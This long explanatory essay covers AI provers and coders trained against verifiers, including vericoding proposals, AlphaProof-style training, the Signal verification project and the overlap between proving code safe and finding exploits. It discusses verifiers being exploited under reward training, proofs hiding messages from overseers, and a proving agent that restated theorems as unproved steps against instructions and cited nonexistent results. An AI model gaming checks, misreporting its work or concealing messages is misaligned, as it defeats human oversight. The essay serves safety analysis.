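# The dangers of superhuman provers and coders trained by reinforcement against verifiers

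## What is a prover or coder trained against a verifier, and why run one that nobody trusts?

Formal verification means proving that a computer program does what its designers require on every possible input. The work is slow by hand, so people have mostly kept it for a few critical systems. AI systems can now write many of these proofs, so some AI safety researchers have proposed having a powerful AI system write software along with a proof that the software is correct. A small, simple program would check the proof. People would run only the software that passed, so they would not need to trust the AI system that wrote it.

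Somebody still has to build that system and keep it on a computer. Developers train such systems largely by automatic reward. The system produces a proof or a program, a checking program accepts or rejects it, and training makes the accepted kind of output more likely. A system that gets very good at this might also be good at breaking into other people's software or fooling the checking program. A thief might copy it, and work on it might show rivals how to build their own. These risks don't cast doubt on the proofs, but they remain even when the proofs are sound.

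### A program, a specification and a proof

Take a program that sorts a list of numbers. A specification is a formal statement of what a program must do, and for sorting it has two conditions. For every input list $x$, the output must be in ascending order, and it must hold exactly the numbers in $x$, each as often as it occurs there:

$$\forall x:\quad \mathrm{Ordered}(\mathrm{sort}(x)) \;\wedge\; \mathrm{Permutation}(\mathrm{sort}(x),\,x)$$

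The permutation condition is easy to forget. Without it, a program that always returned an empty list would meet the specification, because an empty list counts as in order.

A programmer would ordinarily test the program on a few lists. A test suite is a collection of such tests with known answers, and it covers only the inputs that somebody thought of, while a proof covers every possible input. Suppose the program sets one number aside, sorts the rest, and then inserts that number just before the first one that is at least as large, or at the end if there is none. The empty list needs no sorting. If the program sorts every list of $n$ numbers correctly, then on a list of $n+1$ it sorts $n$ of them correctly and inserts the remaining one with smaller numbers before it and numbers at least as large after it. No numbers are lost or added, so the program also sorts lists of $n+1$ correctly,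 and by induction it sorts lists of any length.

A human reader can accept an argument like that and miss a gap in it. A proof assistant is software in which people or AI systems write the argument in a formal language so that a machine can check every step. Most of the systems that matter for this subject use Lean, which is both a programming language and a proof assistant. Users have to trust the kernel, the small part of a proof assistant that does the checking, but they don't have to trust the author of the proof, because the kernel rejects a false step whoever wrote it. In Dafny and Verus (a tool for the language Rust), an automatic solver does much of the proving, and the programmer supplies hints where it gets stuck.

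A verifier is any program that accepts or rejects an output. Examples include proof checkers, test suites, and crash detectors, which report whether an input made a program fail. A prover is an AI system that writes proofs a machine can check, and a coder is one that writes programs, which a test suite usually checks. The same system often does both.

### The proposal

The physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro gave the fullest early statement of the idea in *Provably safe systems* (2023). The paper starts from the claim that even the most powerful artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that matches people at most intellectual work, "can't fake safety by proving an incorrect theorem." People can therefore ask a system they don't understand for a proof and check it, whatever the system's aims are. An AI system is untrusted, in this sense, when its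 users assume nothing about its aims or reliability and use only the outputs they have checked.

The scheme depends on proofs being much easier to check than to find. A proof is a string of symbols, and the number of candidate strings grows exponentially with length. If each symbol could take two values, a proof of 40 symbols would be one of $2^{40}$ candidates, about 1.1 trillion. A clever prover that saw how to split the task into two halves of 20 symbols each would have to search only $2^{20}+2^{20}$ candidates, about two million. Intelligence can therefore shorten the search enormously, but checking requires none. Tegmark and Omohundro give the example of Metamath, an older proof system whose checker is about 300 lines of Python and takes time proportional to the length of the proof.

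Tegmark and Omohundro divide the work into discovering the algorithm, writing the specification, writing code that meets it, and proving that the code does. They would have humans write the specification, with AI help, and leave the rest to machines, except that no AI may write the proof checker. The product is proof-carrying code, a term from George Necula's 1998 thesis for software that comes with a proof of its own compliance. They expect that powerful deployed programs of this kind will generally not be neural networks, whose inner workings look too messy to verify.

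In a short talk, *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark (2025) later made the point more bluntly, asking the field not to deploy its most powerful neural networks at all. Developers would instead use the networks to learn new algorithms and then have them write those algorithms as verified software. If the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio worked out how to fly a rocket to the space station, Tegmark says, people would ask him to code the method and then verify the code, rather than send him up to steer the rocket. Tegmark calls having an AI write a program together with its proof "vericoding"; others call it verified synthesis.

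The motive is partly to save labour. Formal verification has stayed rare because it takes far more work than programming does. *You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This*, an essay from Galois, a company that specialises in formal methods, argues that AI could remove that extra labour and free defenders from racing to patch one flaw after another. Tegmark and Omohundro also give a theoretical reason. A computer has finitely many states, so if no proof of a safety property exists, they infer from Gödel's completeness theorem that there must be a way to violate it, and a capable enough adversary may find it.

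That inference holds for a mathematical model of the computer, and real machines can depart from the model. In the blog post *who watches the watchers*, a programmer ran a verified version of zlib, a widely used compression library, on many generated inputs and found a memory error in the Lean runtime, the supporting code on which the verified program ran. *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification* (2026), which describes a framework for proof-writing agents, similarly cautions that a successful check in Lean establishes correctness relative to the statement and whatever that statement depends on. Engineers can narrow these limits on what a proof guarantees by proving more of the layers underneath.

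Only humans are fairly good at turning their own unspoken knowledge into explicit code, and Tegmark and Omohundro concede in their 2023 paper that an AI may need to be at the level of AGI before it can do the same for everything it knows. In that case, the method would become available only after the system it was meant to make safe already existed. In his talk, Tegmark conjectures, more hopefully, that the share of a network's knowledge it can export as code grows with its intelligence. If he is right, the best prover for this purpose is also the most capable system anyone has built, and people have to run it before it has produced any verified software.

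### How well it works so far

In the talk, Tegmark gave success rates for vericoding of 82% in Dafny, 44% in Rust and 27% in Lean. The figures come from *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025), which he co-authored. The researchers gave nine commercial and open models a specification with the code and proof left blank, passed any error messages back, and allowed five attempts on most tasks. The quoted rates count a task as solved if at least one of the nine models solved it.

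| Language | Best single model | At least one of nine models |
|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 67.5% (Claude Opus 4.1) | 82.2% |
| Rust, with Verus | 30.9% (GPT-5) | 44.3% |
| Lean | 17.9% (GPT-5) | 26.8% |

The same is true of Tegmark's other figure, a rise from 68% to 96% in one year on the easier job of proving existing Dafny code correct. The best single model reached 89%. Most of the tasks had solutions under 100 lines. The researchers inspected a sample of the successes by hand and judged about 9% of the specifications too weak (the empty-list problem from the sorting example) and another 15% badly translated from another language.

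These models are old now, and later tests are harder. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) had agents write and prove whole multi-file projects in Lean. One sample specification, for a toy bank, requires every new account to have a balance of zero. The best agent completed 27 of the 43 projects and proved no specifications on the hardest ones. Results drop much further when the AI also has to write the specification. In *VeriContest* (2026), a set of competitive-programming problems, GPT-5.5 wrote correct code for 97.5% of the problems and an acceptable specification for 57%, but produced specification, code and proof together for only 6.8%. This is some support for leaving specifications to people, as *Open tools and standards for scaling software verification* (Tegmark, 2026) still does.

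The division of labour has worked on widely used software when experts steered it. In November 2026 Google DeepMind announced AlphaProof Code, a framework of AI agents that verified the core cryptographic code of the Signal messaging protocol. According to ETV Bharat's *AlphaProof Code* (2026), human experts reviewed every specification, agents wrote more than six million lines of Lean, and the work took four weeks, where expert teams have historically needed years. Readers still have to trust some 26,000 lines of specification and machine description, by the count in Libnanews' *Signal*, along with assumptions about the low-level cryptographic components. That is roughly one trusted line for every 250 lines of proof.

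### What the check leaves untouched

A passed check certifies a program but gives no information about the prover, which still exists after the proof is finished, runs on somebody's computers, and will take other requests. Tegmark's comparison with Bengio leaves this out. Bengio's colleagues have reasons to trust him, and nobody can copy him or put him to work for a thief. A trained model consists of its weights, the numbers adjusted in training, and anyone with a copy of them can run the model and train it further.

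How much else a prover can do depends on how its developers built it. AlphaProof, which Google DeepMind (2024) presented as a system that trains itself to prove statements in Lean, was fairly specialised. By 2026, according to Aarhus University's account of a successor, AlphaProof Nexus, the strongest provers were mostly general language models inside software that lets them use tools and try again. Such a model can read and write ordinary code, and its operator can ask it about a program's faults as easily as about its correctness. The Signal team did this to test whether their system could tell sound code from unsound. They put two old, already corrected bugs back into an isolated copy, and in both cases the system produced a machine-checked proof that the copy was insecure.

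In computer security, a vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker could use, and an exploit is an input or program that uses it to gain something for the attacker. If the sorting program wrote past the end of its memory whenever a list was too long, that would be a vulnerability. A list crafted so that the overflow ran the attacker's own commands would be an exploit.

Whoever has access to the prover could use it to cause harm. A company, a government or a single employee might ask for exploits, and the system might comply. This could happen even if nothing is wrong with the system's aims, so research that makes AI systems follow their operators' wishes doesn't protect against it.

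It could also come from somebody who was never meant to have the system. Tegmark and Omohundro mention a language model whose weights leaked within a week after Meta gave academic researchers access. Once the weights are out, the original holder can no longer enforce its rules about use.

The system might also act harmfully while its developers are training or running it, before any proof reaches the checker. Proving agents today often have access to files, a command line and a network, so they could do more harm than a prover that can only output symbols for the kernel to read. This is why *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT* confines them to an isolated environment. A LessWrong post, *pivotal acts using an unaligned agi*, describes a much tighter arrangement in which the checker discards the proof and reports only a single bit, whether the proof was valid. That would stop a proof from carrying a hidden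 message to a human reader, but it would also discard the software that Tegmark and Omohundro want the prover to produce.

Their answer to misuse and theft is hardware that will not run any program without a proof of compliance. A stolen model would be useless on such a machine. But they admit that some components of their scheme do not yet exist, and the prover itself would be hard to accommodate. It is a neural network, which they think is too messy to verify, so the hardware would have to exempt it or apply a weaker rule, such as a limit on where its outputs may go. Until somebody builds such hardware, the prover runs on ordinary machines and security.

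Whether building a prover speeds up other people's work is a separate question, which remains even if the system never leaks, never misbehaves and has a scrupulous owner. Supporters of verified software want its tools to spread. The British research agency ARIA, for example, is funding an open-source toolkit through its Safeguarded AI programme. Bursuc and colleagues released their benchmark publicly and named reinforcement learning as a likely way to raise the scores. Each task pairs a specification with a verifier that can grade any attempt, and a laboratory training a prover for any purpose needs many such tasks.

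## How does the training work, and how much of it is tied to mathematics?

Training a prover by automatic reward is a form of reinforcement learning that repeats a loop. The training program picks a task, such as a theorem stated in Lean with the proof left blank. The model writes several attempts, and the verifier scores each one, usually 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. The training program then adjusts the model's weights to make the successful attempts more likely. Nobody needs to show the model a correct proof or read the ones it finds, so the loop can run millions of times.

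### From a score to a change in the weights

The adjustment needs a rule for how much each attempt should count. *Leanabell-Prover* (2025), which describes a prover that gets its rewards from the Lean compiler, uses a common one called Group Relative Policy Optimization. It compares each attempt with the others on the same task. If $G$ attempts earn rewards $R_1,\dots,R_G$, the advantage of attempt $i$ is

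$$A_i=\frac{R_i-\mathrm{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\mathrm{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}$$

Suppose the model makes eight attempts and one passes. The mean reward is $1/8=0.125$, and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.125\times0.875}\approx0.331$. The success has an advantage of $0.875/0.331\approx+2.65$, and each failure has $-0.125/0.331\approx-0.38$. In simplified form, the training program then changes the weights $\theta$ in the direction

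$$\Delta\theta\;\propto\;\sum_{i=1}^{G}A_i\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(o_i\mid q)$$

Here $\pi_\theta(o_i\mid q)$ is the probability that the model produces attempt $o_i$ when given task $q$, and the gradient $\nabla_\theta$ gives the direction in which to change the weights to make that attempt more likely. The update moves the weights in that direction if the advantage is positive and in the opposite direction if it is negative. Real implementations also limit the size of each update.

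Rare successes count most under this rule. If a share $p$ of the attempts pass, each success has an advantage of $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$, which is 1 when half of them pass and about 5.6 when one in 32 does. If all the attempts fail or all pass, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the task. Leanabell-Prover therefore gave its model 32 tries at each problem and kept the problems it solved between 2 and 16 times. Much of the difference between provers lies in how their developers find tasks that the model solves sometimes but not always.

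### AlphaProof

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof builds a proof one step at a time. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes the method in full. People usually write Lean proofs with tactics, short commands that each change what remains to be proved. AlphaProof's neural network, which has 3 billion weights, takes the current state of the proof as text and outputs a list of tactics to try and an estimate of how many more steps the proof needs. Each tactic subtracts one point from the total reward, so the shortest proof has the highest reward.

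A search program uses these outputs to explore many possible proofs. Google DeepMind adapted it from AlphaZero, its earlier system for chess, Go and shogi. The search starts at the theorem and follows promising tactics until it reaches a state it has not explored. It asks the network for new tactics there, runs them in Lean, and uses the network's estimate to update its view of the whole path. At each state $s$ it picks the tactic $a$ with the highest value of

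$$Q(s,a)+c(s)\,\pi(a\mid s)^{1/\tau}\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{N(s,a)+1}$$

The first term, $Q$, is larger when the proof seems closer to finished. The second is larger for tactics that the network rates highly and the search has seldom tried ($N$ counts earlier visits). The factor $c(s)$ sets the weight given to exploration, and $\tau$ controls how closely the search follows the network's preferences.

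Before any reinforcement learning, the network trained on about 300 billion tokens (word fragments) of code and mathematical text. It then learned to imitate about 300,000 steps from Mathlib, Lean's library of human-written proofs. Reinforcement learning required far more problems than people had ever written in Lean, because a prover needs a new theorem each time, whereas a chess program can always start from the same position. Hubert and colleagues had a language model translate about 1 million problems from ordinary language into about 80 million Lean statements, with many translations of each problem.

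Many of the translations were wrong, but AlphaProof could still train on them, because a mistranslated problem is still a statement that it can try to prove or disprove. The system chose at random which of these to try on each attempt. Mistakes matter more when a prover is used on real software, where an error in the specification can make the proof worthless.

A scheduling program favoured new problems and those that AlphaProof solved only some of the time, and it allowed more search after each failure. AlphaProof discarded failed attempts and trained the network to predict the tactics in successful proofs and disproofs, instead of using the group-relative formula. Both methods make successful steps more likely, but the group-relative one also makes the steps in failed attempts less likely.

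The main training took about 80,000 TPU-days, equivalent to 4,000 TPUs (Google's AI chips) running for 20 days. Translating the problems took more, about 100,000 TPU-days.

AlphaProof can also keep training after someone gives it a problem. If ordinary search fails, a language model writes hundreds of thousands of variants of the problem, such as simpler cases and generalisations, and AlphaProof runs its training loop on them. It can learn from solving the easier variants even when it can't yet solve the original. On 258 past problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students, AlphaProof solved 33.2% with two minutes on one chip and 43.7% with 12 hours. With 500 TPU-days of extra training per problem, it solved 58.3%.

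At the 2024 olympiad, experts translated the five problems outside geometry into Lean by hand. AlphaProof proved three of them, including the hardest, which only five contestants solved. It needed two to three days of this extra training for each, far longer than contestants get. A separate system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem. Together they scored 28 points out of 42, one point short of a gold medal.

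### DeepSeek's open provers

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, publishes the weights of its provers. *DeepSeek-Prover-V2* (2025) is the latest version that Hubert and colleagues compare with AlphaProof. Its main idea is subgoal decomposition. A general language model sketches a proof and splits the theorem into smaller statements, and a smaller prover tries to prove each one. If it proves them all, the pieces form a complete proof of a theorem that was too hard to prove in one go.

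Unlike AlphaProof, the model writes a whole proof without a step-by-step tree search. It also learns to reason in ordinary language before writing Lean. The survey *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) describes the pairing of two models as a way to join informal and formal reasoning. Another prover, Kimina-Prover, mixes both kinds within a single line of reasoning.

Hubert and colleagues report that DeepSeek-Prover-V2 solved 5.3% of a set of 189 problems from the Putnam competition for undergraduates, while AlphaProof solved 27.9% with two minutes of computing per problem. Other developers' systems soon did much better on newer Putnam problems. According to *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026), Seed-Prover 1.5 solved 11 of the 12 problems from the 2025 competition. AxiomProver and the open-source Numina-Lean-Agent each solved all 12.

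### General models in a loop with Lean

*Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues, 2026) describes AlphaProof Nexus, the successor to AlphaProof, which connects general language models to Lean. In the system's simplest form, Gemini 3.1 Pro edits a draft proof, Lean reports any errors, and the model tries again. If a round ends with gaps in the proof, the model leaves a note on what it learned, and the next round starts from there. Lean's feedback guides the model's edits but is not used as a training reward, so this loop does not change the model's weights.

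A fuller version can also send parts of a proof to AlphaProof, and it keeps a shared pool of drafts for many copies of the model to build on. Lean can only check whether a draft is a finished proof, so a cheaper language model compares the unfinished drafts and ranks them by how promising they look.

The researchers ran the full version on 353 open problems from the collection of the mathematician Paul Erdős and his collaborators, all of which people had already stated in Lean. It solved nine, two of which had been open for 56 years. The researchers also had Gemini translate 492 open questions from the Online Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS) into Lean. The agent proved 44 that a manual review found to be correctly translated and previously unproven.

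Tsoukalas and colleagues then tried simpler systems on the nine Erdős problems that the full version had solved.

| System | Solved, out of nine |
|---|---|
| Full version, with AlphaProof and shared drafts | 9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Lean alone | 9 |
| The same simple loop with smaller Gemini models | 0 |
| AlphaProof alone | 0 |

AlphaProof's main benefit was lower cost. In a comparison on six of the problems, adding it to the simple loop made little difference on four and lowered the cost on two. The full version was two to five times cheaper than the simpler agents on two of the harder problems, but about half as cost-efficient on the rest. Tsoukalas and colleagues put the cost of AlphaProof itself at about $60 per problem and expect the full version's remaining advantage to shrink as general models improve.

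The comparison covers only problems that the full version had already solved, so it doesn't show whether the simple loop would have solved others among the 353. Nor does it show that reinforcement learning has become less important. Hubert and colleagues cite OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 as evidence that large-scale reinforcement learning improves the reasoning of general language models. Specialised training on Lean seems to matter less than it did, but general models may get some of their skill from the same kind of training loop.

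In its failed attempts, the agent often moved the whole difficulty of a problem into one unproved step that restated the theorem in slightly different words, even when instructed not to. It also claimed that some unproved steps were known results, but the researchers found that those results did not exist. Lean does not accept a proof with a gap, so it rejected both kinds of attempt.

Two later papers are consistent with this. *LeanMarathon* (2026) describes a framework that produced complete Lean proofs of seven theorems from two research papers. Its developers also tried Aristotle, a commercial prover with a specially trained search model, and it failed on both papers after tens of hours. Aristotle had reached gold-medal level at the 2025 olympiad. *h1* (2026) reports proofs of eight targets from Formal Conjectures, the public collection that supplied the Erdős problems, though two of the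 statements had to be corrected first.

### How far "superhuman" is justified

Solving nine out of 353 problems is impressive, but OpenAI's results later in the year went much further. Its *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a solution to one of the seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute, a US foundation, offers $1 million each. The Navier–Stokes equations describe the motion of fluids, and the problem is whether a smooth flow can break down, with its speed growing without limit in a finite time. The paper presents a proof that it can. According to Mint's *What is Navier-Stokes problem?*, the proof covers versions of the problem in which a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. The official rules allow this.

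International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours* reports that the company first had nearly 100 AI agents work for about 50 hours on the Euler equations, a related problem. Some 10,000 agents then worked on Navier–Stokes for 88 hours, and another AI model spent 17 hours putting the result into Lean.

Outsiders have partly confirmed the claim. On the day of the announcement, Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) accepted the result in its headline but noted a controversy. In October a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that the Lean proof does not match the proof in OpenAI's written paper. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen thinks the Lean version does solve the problem, and that OpenAI says its models may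 have found two different proofs. The Lean check therefore supports the result but not the argument in the paper, which mathematicians still have to check.

OpenAI published 722 more manuscripts on 6 October, many with Lean proofs, and warned that the results without them could contain errors. Later that month it announced a proof of the Kakeya conjecture in all dimensions and a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The conjecture concerns rotating a needle in as little space as possible, and the hypothesis is a widely used assumption about how hard certain computing problems are. Dir.bg's *OpenAI твърди, че AI модели са решили трудни задачи в математиката*, a Bulgarian news report, says that a Lean version of each result followed within a day. The computer scientists Russell Impagliazzo, Ramamohan Paturi and Ryan Williams were to lead the checking of the disproof.

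The best-confirmed of OpenAI's results concerns Yang–Mills theory, the equations behind three of the four fundamental forces. Another Millennium problem asks for a proof that the theory is mathematically sound and that it predicts no massless particles. OpenAI claimed only the first part. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that five outside physicists accepted this claim in November. They checked that the Lean statement matched the problem and relied on Lean to check the proof, which is about a million lines of code. They said "we do not claim to fully understand" the 1,147-page written version. Tegmark and Omohundro proposed a very similar division of labour for software.

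Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* says that AI helped researchers prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about how the prime numbers are spread out, and that specialists in computer-checked mathematics have certified the proof. Mathematicians disagree about how much such a proof is worth if no person has read all of it.

The best systems can now fairly be called superhuman at finding proofs for some clearly stated problems, but not yet at mathematics as a whole. They have taken days to solve problems that experts had worked on for decades. The physicist Edward Witten, who helped write the official Yang–Mills problem, calls OpenAI's result a "very important milestone" but points out that it builds on methods that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. He knows of no similar starting point for the second part of the problem and guesses that a solution is far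 off. People still choose most of the problems and check that the formal statements match the intended problems.

### What can be exchanged

Very little of this machinery is specific to mathematics. The network that proposes the next step, often called the policy, can be a general language model, as in AlphaProof Nexus. AlphaProof's search has some features designed for proofs, such as its handling of a goal that splits into several smaller ones, but the basic search came from board games. Hubert and colleagues note that researchers have used the same family of methods to find faster algorithms for sorting and multiplying matrices. The group-relative formula needs only a reward and a probability for each attempt, so it would work the same way if the attempts were computer programs.

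The tasks and the verifier do belong to a particular subject, and developers can replace them.

| Subject | Task | Verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Prove a statement in Lean | Lean's kernel |
| Verified software | Write code and a proof for a specification | Proof checker |
| Ordinary programming | Write a program that does a given job | Test suite |
| Software security | Find an input that makes a program fail | Crash detector |

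Developers already train coding models with test suites, and Xiaomi included security tasks in the training of its MiMo-V2.6 models.

Replacing these parts can take a lot of resources. Preparing AlphaProof's problems took more computing power than the main training that used them. A new subject needs a large supply of tasks that the model can sometimes solve and a verifier fast enough to check millions of attempts. The verifier also has to be hard to exploit, because the loop rewards any attempt that passes, including one that takes advantage of a mistake in the verifier.

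How much retraining a prover needs before it can write ordinary programs depends on its design. AlphaProof's network produces only Lean tactics, so it would need retraining on different tasks. The general model inside AlphaProof Nexus would need no further training, because its operator could change the instructions and connect it to a different verifier.

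## Is proving software safe the same skill as finding how to break it?

The two skills are nearly the same for a single flaw in a single program. A safety proof shows that no input makes the program go wrong, and a careful attempt to write one often turns up an input that does. But a real attack takes much more than such an input, and breaking a cipher is a different kind of problem.

### Proofs and counterexamples

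Write $\mathrm{Bad}(x)$ if running a program on the input $x$ leads to a state that its designers want to rule out, such as writing outside its own memory. The program is safe if

$$\forall x:\ \neg\,\mathrm{Bad}(x)$$

and it is unsafe if

$$\exists x:\ \mathrm{Bad}(x)$$

Each statement is the negation of the other, so exactly one is true. A constructive proof of the second gives an input $w$, called a counterexample, and shows that $\mathrm{Bad}(w)$ holds. This is usually easy to show, because anyone can run the program on $w$.

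Suppose a program stores each incoming message in a row of 200 memory cells. It puts a 16-cell header in front, so a message of length $n$ needs $n+16$ cells, and the program checks that this total is at most 200 before it copies anything. But it keeps all its numbers in single bytes, which hold only the values 0 to 255. A sum that passes 255 overflows and starts again from 0. To prove that the program never writes past the last cell, a prover has to show that for every $n$ from 0 to 255

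$$(n+16)\bmod 256\,\le\,200\;\;\Rightarrow\;\; n+16\,\le\,200$$

The left side is the check that the program makes, and the right side is what its designers wanted. If $n$ is 239 or less, the sum doesn't overflow, the two sides are the same, and the statement holds. If $n$ is 240 or more, the program computes $n-240$, which is at most 15, so the check passes. But the true total is at least 256, so the message doesn't fit. The proof fails in this second case, which also gives the values of $n$ that break the program, 240 to 255. For $n=240$, the program computes a total of 0, accepts the message and writes 256 cells into a space for 200.

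The same analysis also gives the repair. If the program checks $n\le184$ instead, it has no sum to overflow, and the proof goes through.

Random testing would find this bug quickly, because 16 of the 256 possible lengths trigger it. If the program used 64-bit numbers, only 16 of about $1.8\times10^{19}$ lengths would trigger it. Random tests would almost certainly miss them, but the proof would still fail at the same step.

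Overflow conditions like this one are routine in software verification. *ProofCoder* (2026) describes an AI agent for proving them and uses 200 statements from a software verification competition, 30 of them about integer overflow. An earlier agent, AutoRocq, proved 11 of the 30 with GPT-4.1 and 22 with the newer Claude Sonnet 4.5. AlphaProof also practiced refuting statements directly, by trying to disprove many of its training problems.

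### When a proof fails

Failing to prove a program safe does not show that it is unsafe. The program may be faulty, but the prover may also be too weak, or the formal description may not match the program. For example, AutoRocq's failure on eight overflow statements doesn't show that anything overflows.

*The End of Consensus Research?* (2026) deals with this problem in consensus protocols, the rules that let a group of computers agree on one order of events even if some of the computers fail. AI agents describe a protocol in Lean and try to prove that the group behaves like a single machine that handles one request at a time. If the proof fails, researchers have to correct the Lean description or redesign the protocol, depending on which one caused the failure.

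A counterexample can show whether a failed proof points to a real bug, because people can try it on the actual program. *FCP* (2026) describes a system that does this automatically for code written by language models. When a proof fails, a solver picks inputs that violate the requirement, and the system replays them on the code. Its developers first tested the code on up to millions of calls. Of the 1,535 requirements that passed those tests, the system proved 1,517 for every possible input and another 11 up to a limit. The other seven failed, and one of those failures exposed a planted bug that the tests had missed because it took six calls to trigger.

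For a protocol, the counterexample is a sequence of steps by the attacker. The tool Verifpal searches for such sequences. Symbolic Software (2026) ran it on a model of X3DH, an earlier method by which Signal users agreed on their first secret key, followed by three messages. The company had deleted one character from the model, the question mark that makes a user stop if a signature is invalid. In 0.28 seconds, Verifpal reported that the first message was no longer confidential and printed the attack.

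Finding an attack is generally easier than proving that there is none, because the search can stop at the first success. *Small Leaks Sink Great Ships* (2026), which analyses security protocols with the Tamarin tool, describes proofs about every possible run as those "where the search has to be exhausted." Proofs about large programs also get very long, and an attacker does not have to write them. *SafeJIT* (2026), which verifies an engine that turns programs into machine code as they run, reports about 485,000 lines of Lean for 6,500 lines of C, a ratio of about 75 to 1.

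An attacker could therefore use a system that has never written a proof. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Graph Is the Verifier*, trained a small open model with 7 billion weights to detect vulnerabilities directly. The model looks up how different parts of a program connect, then gives a verdict with evidence. In training, it was rewarded for matching the known answer and the evidence that a stronger model cited. The researchers tested it on pairs of functions (self-contained pieces of a program), one vulnerable and one repaired. It judged both correctly in 37.8% of pairs, compared with 27.3% for Claude Opus 4.7. The model is far from reliable, but it cost much less to run than the larger models.

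A good prover therefore has most of the skills needed to find flaws, but a system that is good at finding flaws may be unable to prove anything. The prover has the advantage on bugs like the 64-bit overflow, which careful reasoning reveals but testing almost never does.

### AlphaProof Code

In the most ambitious test of this on widely used software, Google DeepMind spent four weeks using AlphaProof Code to verify the core of libsignal, the library that the Signal app uses to encrypt messages.

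The proofs cover two parts of the protocol. PQXDH lets two people agree on a first secret key even if one of them is offline, and the Triple Ratchet keeps replacing the keys as they talk. Libnanews lists the properties as confidentiality, authentication and protection after certain compromises. For instance, someone who steals a phone's current keys should not be able to read earlier messages, and should lose access to later ones once the theft has ended and the keys have changed.

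The team proved these properties of the compiled library, meaning the instructions that an Arm processor runs under Linux. A compiler produces these instructions from the source code that programmers write and can introduce mistakes, so proving the compiled version removes the need to trust the compiler. The team had to trust a formal description of the processor instead. Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol* describes how agents first defined the processor's instructions, registers and memory in Lean, along with the behaviour of a Linux process. People and agents then wrote the specifications, and agents later audited the finished proofs, marking about 1% of the codebase for human review.

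Tom's Hardware counts roughly 6.5 million lines of Lean, of which 1.2 million concern the mathematics of the protocol and 5.3 million show that the machine instructions carry it out. *Formal Verification of Signal’s Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026) gives a lower figure of "over three million lines," perhaps because it counts only part of the Lean code. The specifications are far shorter than the proofs, but the researchers report that "the majority of our effort went not into proofs but into specifications."

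They also had to make assumptions about the low-level cryptography, the routines that scramble data and compute keys. For each routine, the proof assumes a contract, which is a statement of how the routine behaves. Some of these assumptions are about code and could themselves be proved. *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026) reports such proofs for two algorithms in Microsoft's SymCrypt library: ML-KEM, which sets up shared keys, and SHA-3, which computes short fingerprints of data. SymCrypt is a different library, so its proofs don't apply to Signal. Other assumptions are mathematical, such as how hard it is to recover a key, and checking the code cannot establish them.

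A separate project called Signal Shot aims to verify Signal's protocol and the Rust source code that implements it. According to slides from the Lean FRO (2026), the non-profit that develops Lean, the project is a joint effort with Signal and Max Tegmark's Beneficial AI Foundation.

The clearest evidence that AlphaProof Code can find flaws as well as rule them out comes from the two old bugs that the researchers put back. ETV Bharat reports that the system proved the versions with these bugs insecure, but The Indian Express' *Google DeepMind used AI to test Signal's encryption* says only that it identified security flaws in older versions and showed that those versions could not be verified. A failure to verify might only reflect a weak prover, whereas a proof of insecurity shows that the property fails in the model. Libnanews writes that the modified versions violated the expected properties,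 which fits ETV Bharat's account.

The researchers chose which known bugs to restore, so the test doesn't measure how often the system would find unknown bugs.

The project found no new vulnerabilities in the code it analysed. This is weak evidence about its ability to find them, because if the proofs are right, the verified code contained no violations of the properties they cover. Specialists had also already studied Signal closely. *Helping Secure Signal's Post-Quantum Transition* (Bhargavan, 2025) describes how the verification company Cryspen helped Signal analyse and improve PQXDH from 2023 and then worked on a newer part of the protocol from the start of its design.

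Results on a broader range of software look very different. *Pre-QED* (2026) reports that a pipeline of AI agents produced checked proofs and uncovered hundreds of bugs when applied to 239 entry points (places where other programs can call in) across 123 software libraries. The agents found the bugs while trying to prove that the code never reaches an error, as in the overflow example. It seems safest to assume that any system able to verify ordinary software on a large scale can also find many of its flaws.

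### From a counterexample to an attack

Suppose an attacker learns that the message program mishandles a length of 240. If another part of the software rejects everything longer than 100 cells, the faulty check is still a bug, but an outsider can't trigger it. This kind of dependence is common. Li and colleagues had a language model examine 138 functions with confirmed vulnerabilities, and it classified 99 as needing evidence from elsewhere in the program for a correct verdict.

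Provers have to deal with the same dependence. To verify a library, somebody has to state how other programs may use it, often by writing a harness, a small program that makes the calls. *Pre-QED* proposes stating the permitted order of calls in temporal logic, which can express rules about what happens before what. For a library that reads files, one rule might be

$$\neg\,\mathrm{read}\;\;\mathcal{W}\;\;\mathrm{open}$$

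This means no program reads a file before opening it ($\mathcal{W}$ stands for "unless and until"). Without the rule, a prover might report a crash that happens only when a program reads a file it never opened. The crash would be a counterexample to the formal statement, but it wouldn't matter to anyone who uses the library properly. If the rules are too strict, the prover will miss bugs that real programs trigger.

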